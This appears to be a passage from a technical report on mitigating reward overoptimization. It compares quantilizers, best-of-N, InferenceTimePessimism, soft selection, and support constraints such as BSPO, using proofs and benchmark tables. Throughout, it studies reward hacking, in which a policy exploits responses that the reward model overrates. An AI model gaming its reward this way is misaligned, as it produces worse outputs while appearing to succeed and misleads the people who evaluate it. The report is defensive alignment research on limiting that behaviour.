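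The proof that no other policy under the cap does better is short. Let t be the proxy reward that only a fraction 1/M of reference responses exceed. The quantilizer's density ratio w_Q is M above t and 0 below it. (Responses that score exactly t share whatever probability is left.) Let w be the ratio of any other policy under the cap. Both ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so subtracting t from every reward doesn't change the comparison, and

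quantilizer's proxy reward − other policy's proxy reward = average of (w_Q − w) · (r̂ − t) under π_ref.

The product is never negative. Above t, neither factor is negative because w can't exceed M, and below t, neither factor is positive because w can't be less than 0.

Under a KL or chi-squared penalty, the best policy's density ratio keeps growing with the proxy reward. With a cap of M, the ratio is 0 below a threshold reward and M above it. A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of responses therefore raises the probability of every response in that tenth by the same factor, including the highest-scoring ones, where the largest errors tend to be.

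### When a quantilizer gives the best guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages −k under the reference policy, then

true reward of the quantilizer ≥ its proxy reward − k/q.

No policy has a better guarantee, because the hidden cost might fall entirely on the response whose probability the policy raised most.

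The best q depends on how much proxy reward there is to gain. Suppose the proxy is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and k is 0.005. The guaranteed true reward is 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q, which reaches its maximum of 0.90 at q = 0.1. The reference policy is guaranteed 0.495. If k were 0.5 or more, the best q would be 1, which means imitating the reference policy. *When to use quantilization* makes the general point that imitation is best unless some fairly common actions do substantially better on the proxy.

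The guarantee weakens if the hidden part can also be positive. An average of −k might then include much larger losses offset by hidden benefits, and the quantilizer could amplify the losses while dropping the benefits. Carey shows that if the benefits can be as large as c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.1 and c = 1, this reduction is 9, far more than a proxy between 0 and 1 could make up for. If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization.

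Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks by training them to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

- In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded the car for being far to the right, while the true reward was for finishing quickly.
- In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, while the true reward was for staying up and moving forward.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, while the true reward also penalized trapping the ball between two bumpers.

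In all three tasks, the quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the proxy, but only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applies. A likely reason is too little data. The top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is about four games, and a network that learns from so few may imitate them badly.

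MIRI also lists weaknesses that Taylor identified. The result depends heavily on the choice of reference distribution, and ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Because density ratios multiply across actions, a cap of 2 on each action lets a sequence of ten actions become 1,024 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to environments with a finite number of states. It treats an unknown penalty in the reward function as the cost and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

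### Best-of-N sampling as a cap of N

Best-of-N sampling has a built-in cap because it can only return a response that appears among its N samples. A response with reference probability p appears with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most Np, so no response becomes more than N times as likely. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same expression to bound the method's KL divergence.

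If no two responses have the same score, the density ratio of a response depends only on its rank. A response that outscores a fraction u of reference responses has a ratio of N·u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 samples must all score lower. Averaging over u gives

- KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,
- chi-squared = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1).

Mroueh proves that these values are exact when scores are continuous and every response has its own score, and upper bounds under weaker conditions. When responses tie, the true values can be much smaller. For example, if a checker accepts 20% of reference responses and gives them all the same score, even an unlimited number of samples makes each accepted response only five times as likely.

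The last column of this table shows how often best-of-N could return a misjudged response if such responses make up one in a million reference responses.

| N | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest share from the misjudged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 49 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 499 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 4,999 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 500,000 | 63% |

At moderate N, best-of-N sampling is much safer than its KL divergence suggests. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9 nats and gives misjudged responses at most 0.1% of the time, while another policy with the same KL could give them 48% of the time.

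The table also shows why best-of-N eventually degrades even though it always obeys a cap. Drawing more samples loosens the cap. A quantilizer that scored 1,000 samples and picked at random from the top 100 would have a cap of about 10, and it could score 100,000 samples and keep the same cap by picking from the top 10,000. Best-of-N has no separate setting for the cap, so using more computation always means optimizing harder.

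### How well best-of-N can do with the right N

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues work out how much this costs. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference responses to the prompt, R the largest possible reward and C(π*) the coverage coefficient of the comparator policy. Once N is somewhat larger than C(π*), the shortfall in true reward is at most, up to a constant factor,

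R · C(π*) · log(R/ε)/N + √N · ε.

The first term covers the risk that none of the samples is as good as a typical response from the comparator. This risk falls as N grows. The second term is the damage from reward errors. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound used earlier, because a cap of N keeps 1 + chi-squared at or below N.

The second term reflects a loss that best-of-N can actually incur. Suppose that ε is 0.01, N is 1,000 and the reward model's only errors are on a set that makes up one in 1,000 reference responses. The model could then overrate that set by 0.32. Best-of-1,000 draws at least one response from the set 63% of the time, and it returns one if the error raises their scores above all others. Huang and colleagues prove that for any N above a constant, there is a problem on which best-of-N has a shortfall of about √N · ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

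When N balances the two terms, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms. They also prove that no choice of N can improve on this rate in general. At this rate, developers would have to cut the reward model's error about 32-fold to cut the shortfall tenfold. At the best possible rate, which is proportional to ε, a tenfold cut in the error would be enough.

Best-of-N reaches the faster rate if the comparator's worst-case density ratio, M*, is small. One could imitate the comparator by accepting each sample with a suitable probability, which averages 1/M*. The chance of rejecting all N samples, about exp(−N/M*), then replaces the slowly falling first term. Setting N to about M* · log(R/ε) gives a shortfall of roughly √M* · ε. But M* can be far larger than C(π*), because one rare response can have a huge ratio while barely affecting the average.

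### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the strength of optimization from the number of samples. It aims for the policy that maximizes the proxy reward minus β times half the chi-squared divergence. The density ratio of that policy is

w = max{0, (r̂ − λ)/β},

where λ is a constant for the prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one.

As with χPO's mixed penalty, the ratio can't exceed 1 + R/β, so the overrated one-in-a-million response stays rare whether the algorithm draws a thousand samples or a billion. With a billion samples, best-of-N would almost always return it.

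The algorithm works in three steps.

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Estimate λ by finding the value at which the ratios of these N samples average 1. The algorithm starts with λ equal to the average score minus β. If any score is below λ, it sets the ratio of the lowest-scoring sample to zero and recalculates λ from the rest, until every remaining score is above λ.
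3. Go through N samples and accept each with probability w/M, where M = (R − λ)/β is the largest possible ratio. Return the first one accepted.

Suppose five samples score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, with β = 0.1 and R = 1. The estimate of λ starts at 0.36 and rises to 0.45 as the algorithm drops the three lowest scores. The samples that scored 0.5 and 0.9 get ratios of 0.5 and 4.5. M is 5.5, so their chances of acceptance are 9% and 82%. With a KL penalty and the same β, the top sample's ratio would be 55 times the second's instead of 9 times.

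Beyond a certain N, extra samples no longer make the results worse, because the algorithm stops at the first acceptance and doesn't search for the highest score. They only make the estimate of λ more precise and reduce the risk of accepting nothing. The algorithm accepts one sample in M on average, so N needs to be only a logarithmic factor larger than R/β. With a KL penalty, the same procedure could need around exp(R/β) samples, which is 485 million for R = 1 and β = 0.05.

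With that many samples, the shortfall is at most, up to a constant factor,

√C(π*) · ε + β · C(π*) + ε²/β,

the same three terms as in the analysis of χPO. Setting β to ε/√C(π*) reduces the bound to √C(π*) · ε, which Huang and colleagues prove is the best that any algorithm can guarantee, up to a constant. This takes about R · √C(π*)/ε samples. An algorithm that can only sample and score responses needs at least about 1/ε of them to reach this rate.

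To compare the two methods, take R = 1, ε = 0.01 and C(π*) = 4, and ignore constants and logarithms. Best-of-N does best with about 54 samples, where its bound is 0.074. InferenceTimePessimism needs about 200 samples, and its bound is 0.02.

Developers don't know ε or C(π*), so they have to tune β instead of N. A poor choice of β does limited harm, because the bound for that β holds however many samples they draw. Accuracy can still fall as N grows, but not below the level the bound guarantees.

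### Results on math and science questions

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, the college math and chemistry questions in MMLU, and the harder math problems in MATH. They used four reward models, ranging from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ARMO-RM (8 billion). Each cell in the table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, first for InferenceTimePessimism with its best β and then for best-of-N with N = 8,192.

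| Reference policy and task | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |
| Phi-3-Small, GSM8K | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
| Phi-3-Small, MMLU | −2.2 / −3.7 | 7.6 / 5.7 | 14.5 / 14.1 | 6.7 / 8.3 |
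| Phi-3-Small, MATH | −1.9 / −4.9 | 9.9 / 5.3 | 20.2 / 20.0 | 12.7 / 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 1.3 / −1.7 | 14.6 / 12.7 | 35.0 / 37.4 | 24.6 / 22.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 10.3 / −20.1 | 46.2 / 47.5 | 129.6 / 133.1 | 91.4 / 102.1 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |
| Llama-3-3B, MMLU | 16.8 / 16.8 | 21.8 / 20.5 | 46.6 / 44.1 | 46.9 / 52.9 |

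The benefit depends mostly on the reward model. With OASST, best-of-N ended below the reference policy in nine of the eleven rows, while InferenceTimePessimism stayed close to it or improved on it. With the other three reward models, best-of-N never fell below the reference. InferenceTimePessimism was usually a little ahead of best-of-N with GEMMA-RM, but behind in seven of the eleven rows with LLAMA-RM and in seven with ARMO-RM. Most of these gaps are within the noise, especially on MMLU, where the standard errors are about 5 to 11 points. The gap is larger than the noise with Mistral and ARMO-RM on GSM8K, where best-of-N gained 64% and InferenceTimePessimism 53%.

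The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but fixed N at a large value. They acknowledge that best-of-N performs about as well when N is tuned too, and attribute this to answers being either right or wrong. If 20% of reference responses are correct, the policy that picks evenly among them has a ratio of 5 for every response it gives, so its coverage coefficient and worst-case ratio are both 5. Best-of-N is then close to optimal in theory as well. A graded reward, such as the quality of a written proof, might separate the methods, but these experiments didn't include one. A small trial on 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0 was too noisy to show a difference.

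The reward models' scores help explain the losses. On one GSM8K problem, the highest ARMO-RM score for any wrong answer was below the highest score for a correct one. With enough samples, the highest-scoring answer will then always be correct, so caution can only hurt. InferenceTimePessimism may also reject every sample when β is small. Huang and colleagues then fall back on best-of-N, which caused a small dip in accuracy at some sample sizes.

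### Softer selection

Other methods keep the N samples but rely less on the single highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-N, which picks each sample with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β). The density ratio is still capped at N. As N grows with β fixed, the method approaches the KL-penalized policy, so additional samples eventually stop loosening the constraint. However, density ratios can still grow exponentially with the score.

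Best-of-Poisson draws the number of samples at random, as 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, the result is within 0.007 nats of the KL-penalized policy with the same average proxy reward. No response can become more than μ + 1 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and μ + 1 is also the average number of samples. Developers can therefore imitate different KL penalties by changing μ, without training a new model for each.

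Khalaf and colleagues prove that as N grows in best-of-N, or μ in Best-of-Poisson, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem also allows the true reward to keep rising, keep falling, or fall and then rise. The result is useful in practice because a single turning point is easy to find. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting where slightly stronger selection would leave the average true reward unchanged. For soft best-of-N, this is where the proxy no longer correlates with the true reward among the selected responses.

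HedgeTune needs true rewards for a calibration sample, perhaps from a stronger but more expensive judge. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with the best β gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. In a more realistic test with small reward models trained on noisy preferences, soft selection reached the peak true reward and avoided the later decline. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to ignore it.

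Results for robots are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection with 75 candidate actions on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Without selection, the model completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and the better settings raised that by about 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

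### Penalizing unfamiliar responses one by one

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object that InferenceTimePessimism, which Block also co-authored, is too conservative because it restrains the whole distribution, including unusual responses that are good. Their method, caution, lowers each response's score according to how unfamiliar the response looks, then picks the response with the highest adjusted score.

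A small network measures how unfamiliar a response is. It is trained on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. Its prediction error is low on responses like those it has seen and high on others, so the error serves as the penalty. The network was trained only on responses to GSM8K prompts, and the method was tested with the OASST reward model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

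| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. But on both benchmarks outside the predictor's training data, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking response worked even better. The reward model was evidently unreliable there, so these results don't show how well caution would work with a reliable one.

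Yu and colleagues also trained the predictor on the features of a random network, as earlier work on exploration did, but accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 then never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% with the reward model's features. They prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting with linear rewards. Unlike InferenceTimePessimism, however, caution picks the highest score among N samples, so its cap loosens as N grows. If the reward model overrates a kind of response that is familiar to the predictor, that kind would still become more common with every increase in N.

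## Restricting the policy to behaviour found in the data

A cap on the density ratio limits good responses as well as bad ones. If the data contain a rare but excellent response, a cap of 10 keeps it rare. A support constraint forbids responses that are absent from the data but lets the policy shift probability among the rest as far as the reward justifies.

### Support constraints in offline reinforcement learning

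The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier behaviour. Many offline algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. They calculate it by adding the immediate reward to the value of the next state's action with the highest estimated value. If the record contains no example of that action, its value is a guess, and choosing the highest estimate tends to select guesses that are too high. The error then spreads to the values of earlier states. An offline agent can't discover the error by trying the overrated action.

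*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes BCQ as one of the first methods to constrain the policy for this reason. BCQ trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data and chooses among them by estimated value, much as best-of-N sampling chooses among responses. Its successor BEAR, from *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), searches for the best policy with the same support as the recorded behaviour.

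The survey also summarizes the argument for matching the support of the data rather than its whole distribution. A policy that must resemble the data must also copy its poor behaviour. Suppose the recorded agents in some state took a good action 5% of the time and a poor one 95% of the time. Always taking the good action requires a density ratio of 20, a KL divergence of 3.0 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 19. A KL limit of 1 nat would allow the good action 56% of the time, a chi-squared limit of 1 would allow it 27% of the time, and a ratio cap of 2 would allow it 10% of the time. A support constraint would allow it every time. The difference grows with the length of the task. Choosing the good action in ten such states in a row requires a KL divergence of 30 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 10 trillion, but stays within the support.

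In continuous action spaces, it is hard to tell where the support ends. BEAR approximates a support constraint by limiting the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of sampled actions. With few samples, this distance is about the same whether the recorded actions keep their real frequencies or are spread evenly over the support, so the limit mostly penalizes leaving the support. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that the justification for this approximation is largely empirical, and reports numerical instability on some narrow datasets. According to the survey, another study found that the choice of divergence, such as MMD or KL, mattered far less than a thorough search over the other settings.

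*Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic* also makes the more basic criticism that the constraint stops the agent from generalizing beyond its data. Some untried actions are much safer than others. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) separates untried actions that lie between recorded ones from those that lie beyond them. Data on both sides constrain the value estimates in between, but nothing limits the estimates further out. In its experiments, the recorded actions had an average size of about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum, while the actions with the highest estimated value almost always lay at the edge of the possible range.

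An untried action can also be the best one. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) tests this with ten actions whose rewards depend on five shared features. The data for each task cover seven actions chosen at random, so the best action is missing from the data in about three tasks out of ten. An agent can still infer that action's reward from the features, but a support constraint would forbid choosing it. The paper makes a similar criticism of conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method whose penalty doesn't distinguish harmful untried actions from useful ones.

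### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues brought the idea to language models with Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), partly inspired by an offline method called Supported Policy Optimization. BSPO treats writing a response as a series of decisions, where the state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action a is the next token.

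The relevant data are the responses used to train the reward model, since those are what it has learned to score. Let b(a | s) be the probability that token a follows text s in these data. (Dai and colleagues write β, which this report uses for the penalty coefficient.) A token is supported if b(a | s) is above zero, and a single unsupported token makes the whole response unsupported. Dai and colleagues reason that once a response contains an unsupported token, everything the policy writes afterwards builds on text that was not in the reward model's training data.

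The usual way to find a policy's values is to apply the Bellman operator repeatedly. It replaces each Q(s, a) with

r(s, a) + γ · (average of Q(s′, a′) when the policy picks a′),

where s′ is the state after adding token a. BSPO uses this formula for supported tokens. For unsupported tokens, it ignores the reward model and sets Q(s, a) to Q_min, the lowest value possible.

Suppose that after a supported token, the policy adds another supported token 90% of the time, and the finished response scores 1. The other 10% of the time, it adds an unsupported token, and the reward model gives the result a 5. Ignoring discounting, the ordinary formula values the first token at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, and training would push the policy towards the response that scores 5. If the unsupported token is instead assigned a Q_min of −15, the first token is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−15) = −0.6, and training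 makes the unsupported token less likely. Once the policy no longer uses the unsupported token, the first token is worth 1 under either formula.

BSPO's main appeal is that its penalty disappears when the policy stays within the support of the data. A KL or chi-squared penalty still lowers the score of any response that has become more likely, no matter how well the data cover it.

### The convergence theorem

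Dai and colleagues first prove that applying the modified operator to any two sets of values shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. Applying it repeatedly therefore converges to the same set of values from any starting point. In that set, every unsupported token has the value Q_min, and every supported token has a value between Q_min and its ordinary value.

An update that picks the highest-valued token in every state then picks only supported tokens. If the policy already uses only supported tokens, their modified values equal their ordinary values, so their ranking is the same as it would be without the constraint. Each update therefore raises the average reward until the policy is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

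The improvement begins only once the policy is supported. If the starting model uses unsupported tokens that score well, the first update removes them and can lower the reward. The theorem also assumes exact values and updates that switch directly to the best token. In practice, BSPO estimates values with a neural network and updates the policy in small PPO steps.

### Estimating the support

The method requires an estimate of b. Dai and colleagues get one by keeping the language model's original output layer alongside the reward model's scoring layer, so their model, ScoreLM, returns both a score and a distribution over the next token. Its training loss is the usual preference loss plus 0.01 times the usual language-modelling loss on the same responses. ScoreLM predicted preferences about as well as standard reward models at all three sizes tested.

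Since these estimated probabilities are never exactly zero, Dai and colleagues call a token unsupported if its probability is at or below 1 in 10,000. Thresholds of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million also worked well. The policy improved more slowly at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in 10 million. They suggest that the highest threshold rejects some legitimate tokens and the lowest misses some unsupported ones.

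Even a low threshold can reject ordinary text. Suppose that the tokens below the threshold have a combined probability of 0.5% at each position. A 200-token response sampled from b itself would then contain at least one of them 63% of the time.

During training, BSPO applies the penalty to the value of the state that follows an unsupported token. This is equivalent to penalising the token itself, because each token leads to only one next state. The estimated value drops sharply after the token, so PPO makes that token less likely. The main experiments set the minimum value to −15. When the lowest reward was −10, minimum values from −10 to −25 gave similar results. The published algorithm also keeps the usual KL penalty, although the listed settings don't include a coefficient for it.

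### Evidence for BSPO

Dai and colleagues first checked whether reward models fail more often on unsupported responses than on supported ones. They collected the responses that a policy produced during ordinary PPO training and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. They then counted how often the proxy reward model preferred the same response as a larger gold model. In the run with the widest gap, the two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The other two runs gave 71.56% against 62.25%, and 74.81% against 59.01%.

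These gaps are large, but support may not account for all of them. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so the comparison is partly between early responses and late ones. By the later stages, PPO had run for longer, with more chance to find responses that the proxy overrated, so the proxy's accuracy might have fallen on supported responses too.

For the main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter gold model on 57,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. It relabelled 30,000 examples, on which they trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B. They compared BSPO with five baselines:

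- PPO without a KL penalty,
- PPO with a KL penalty,
- Constrained PPO, which tries to hold the proxy reward at a level found in advance to be safe,
- an ensemble of four reward models that subtracts a penalty when they disagree,
- an ensemble of four that uses the lowest of their scores.

With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward rose throughout training and ended highest, while most baselines overoptimized. The number of unsupported tokens per response climbed steeply in the overoptimized runs and stayed low under BSPO. Since BSPO trains the policy to avoid these tokens, the low count mainly shows that the penalty worked.

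Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with PPO under several KL penalty coefficients, plotting gold reward against KL divergence from the starting model. BSPO's gold reward was still rising at divergences where the KL-penalized runs had already declined. Dai and colleagues conclude that the region where the reward model is accurate does not match the set of policies within a fixed KL divergence of the starting model. A KL penalty weak enough to let the policy reach the farthest parts of that region also lets it leave the region elsewhere. The result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping.

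In a more realistic test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback's preferences and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often each method's policy beat the starting model.

| Training steps | PPO | Lowest-score ensemble | BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 50.8% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| 158 | 46.8% | 51.8% | 61.5% |

Proxy reward rose under all three methods, but only BSPO continued to improve as judged by GPT-4o. BSPO also outperformed the other two methods both with 15% of the proxy's training labels corrupted and on the AlpacaFarm dataset.

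DPO won 26% of comparisons against BSPO, and Liu and colleagues' Regularized Preference Optimization won 30%. As Dai and colleagues also point out, these results are weak evidence for the support constraint itself, because BSPO learns from new responses throughout training and the other two learn only from a fixed set of preference pairs. None of their baselines used a chi-squared penalty or a cap on the density ratio, so the experiments show that a support constraint can beat KL but not how it compares with those two methods.

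### Supported responses that the reward model gets wrong

The convergence theorem guarantees that BSPO finds the supported policy with the highest proxy reward. That policy is also the best supported policy under the true reward only if the reward model is accurate on supported responses. Dai and colleagues assume a well-trained reward model, but in their test the proxy disagreed with the gold model on 24% to 28% of pairs with supported responses.

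A support constraint doesn't limit how much probability the policy can put on a response within the support. If every token in the overrated one-in-a-million response passes the threshold, the supported policy with the highest learned reward gives that response every time. A KL budget of 1 nat would have limited its probability to 9.5%, and a density-ratio cap of 10 would have limited it to 0.001%.

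Rare responses are the most likely to cause this problem, because they can be in the data and still be poorly estimated. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' example, the poor option had a reward of 1 on its only recorded try. A support constraint would not have ruled it out, since one try is enough to put an option in the support. One try in 500 is 0.2%, twenty times BSPO's threshold. Unlike Rashidinejad and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm, a support constraint treats an option tried once the same as one tried 455 times.

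A threshold gives some limit on the density ratio π/b. If b is above 1 in 10,000 for every allowed token, the ratio must be below 10,000, because π can't exceed 1. For a one-token response, the chi-squared bound then limits the policy's average error to 100 times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data. But the threshold applies to each token, and the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. For a 100-token response, the limit on the ratio is 10⁴⁰⁰, which makes the error bound too large to be useful.

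A response can therefore pass a check on every token and still be unlike anything in the data. If each of its 100 tokens has a probability of 1 in 5,000, every token is supported, but the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁷⁰. In realistic cases the tokens are more likely, as in the apologies that the learned reward overrated, which made one training run collapse. Apologies are normal in preference data, and a fourth is not very surprising after three, so a token-by-token check might well have let the run continue.

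Such sequences would be impossible if we took the support literally, because b depends on all the preceding text. A token would then count as supported only if the data contained exactly the same prompt and preceding text followed by that token. With two recorded responses to a prompt, the policy could do little more than repeat one of them, and a prompt that isn't in the data would have no supported response.

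BSPO avoids this because ScoreLM generalizes from the recorded responses to similar text. That makes the method usable, but the boundary of the support is then itself an extrapolation. ScoreLM also starts from a pretrained language model, so some tokens may pass the threshold because they are common in ordinary text, even if the preference data contain nothing like them. The score and the support come from the same network, so both may be wrong on the same text.

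A cruder check avoids part of this problem by ignoring context. *Saffron-1* (2025) uses a reward model that scores every possible next token during a search for safe responses. It limits the search to tokens that appear somewhere in the reward model's training data, which excludes, for example, many non-English tokens. The paper shows that the predicted rewards for tokens absent from that data can be arbitrary. The check requires no estimate of b, but it allows any sequence of tokens from the data, however strange.

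Other methods examine the whole response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) looks for outliers in a compressed representation learned by its reward model, and checks whether they match the responses GPT-4 identifies as reward hacking. GPT-4's instructions listed verbose or repetitive text among the signs of hacking, and a token-by-token check can miss such text.

### An independent test with mixed results

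Ono, Ackermann and colleagues used BSPO as a baseline in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wrote their own version because they found no public code, and chose the best of three thresholds for each dataset. Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to training updates that a small change in the reward model would reverse. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat the dataset's reference responses, according to a stronger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano.

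| Task and policy | Starting model | KL-penalized training | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

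On summarization, BSPO clearly beat KL-penalized training with the two smaller policies, for which Ono and colleagues averaged three seeds, but did much worse with the two larger ones. On AlpacaFarm, it ended below the starting model. BSPO's last four results come from a single seed each, but it would be surprising if noise alone explained the differences of 14 and 27 points on the larger summarization models. The AlpacaFarm results also conflict with those of Dai and colleagues, who saw steady improvement on that dataset with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

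One sample from the AlpacaFarm run looks like an unseen sequence of likely tokens. Asked for the seven most iconic locations in Colorado, the BSPO policy named Rocky Mountain National Park and then mostly repeated the name of Denver, but also listed the airport. Each token is plausible once the list has begun to repeat itself, but the stronger reward model scored the answer at −28.5, the lowest of any answer shown for that prompt. A single published sample can't show how often this happened.

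BSPO also took 25% to 32% longer per training step than KL-penalized training, although Dai and colleagues describe ScoreLM's overhead relative to standard PPO as negligible. Part of the difference may arise because the KL-penalized baseline needs no value network. It estimates how good a response is by comparing it with other responses to the same prompt.

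## What each constraint costs in achievable reward

A limit on KL, chi-squared or the density ratio restricts a rare correct answer as much as an equally rare mistake. The loss in achievable reward is easiest to calculate when answers are either right or wrong and the reward model always distinguishes them correctly.

### The best success rate under each budget

Suppose the reference policy solves a task with probability p. Raising the success rate to s costs as much as raising the share of an equally rare set of misjudged responses, so the earlier formulas apply. Solving them for s gives the first three entries below. The best success rate, up to a maximum of 100%, is

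- p + √(C · p(1 − p)) for a chi-squared budget of C,
- M · p for a density-ratio cap of M,
- for a KL budget, the value of s at which s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log[(1 − s)/(1 − p)] uses up the budget,
- 100% for a support constraint, if at least one correct answer is supported.

Dymetman (2026) derives the KL formula in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and notes that the required KL never exceeds log(1/p), however close the policy gets to perfect success. The corresponding upper bounds are 1/p − 1 for chi-squared and 1/p for the density ratio. The table shows the values required for a 90% success rate.

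| Reference success rate | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 7.1 | 9 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 80 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 5.9 | 809 | 900 |
| 1 in a million | 12.1 | 810,000 | 900,000 |

When successes are rare, each tenfold drop in the reference success rate adds about 2.1 nats to the required KL but multiplies the required chi-squared and maximum density ratio by ten. Tight budgets therefore rule out most of the improvement on hard tasks. On the 0.1% task, the matched budgets used earlier (a KL of 0.69 nats, a chi-squared of 1 and a density-ratio cap of 2) allow success rates of 16.5%, 3.3% and 0.2%, respectively.

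On any single task of this kind, though, the choice of divergence doesn't affect which success rates are achievable. All three constraints lead to the same policies, which multiply the probability of every correct answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another, so developers could reach the same success rate by adjusting the budget. The choice matters when one setting has to serve many tasks. With a KL penalty, the β that gives 90% success is 0.45 for the 50% task and 0.11 for the 0.1% task. If the penalty is β times half the chi-squared divergence, the values are 0.63 and 0.0011.

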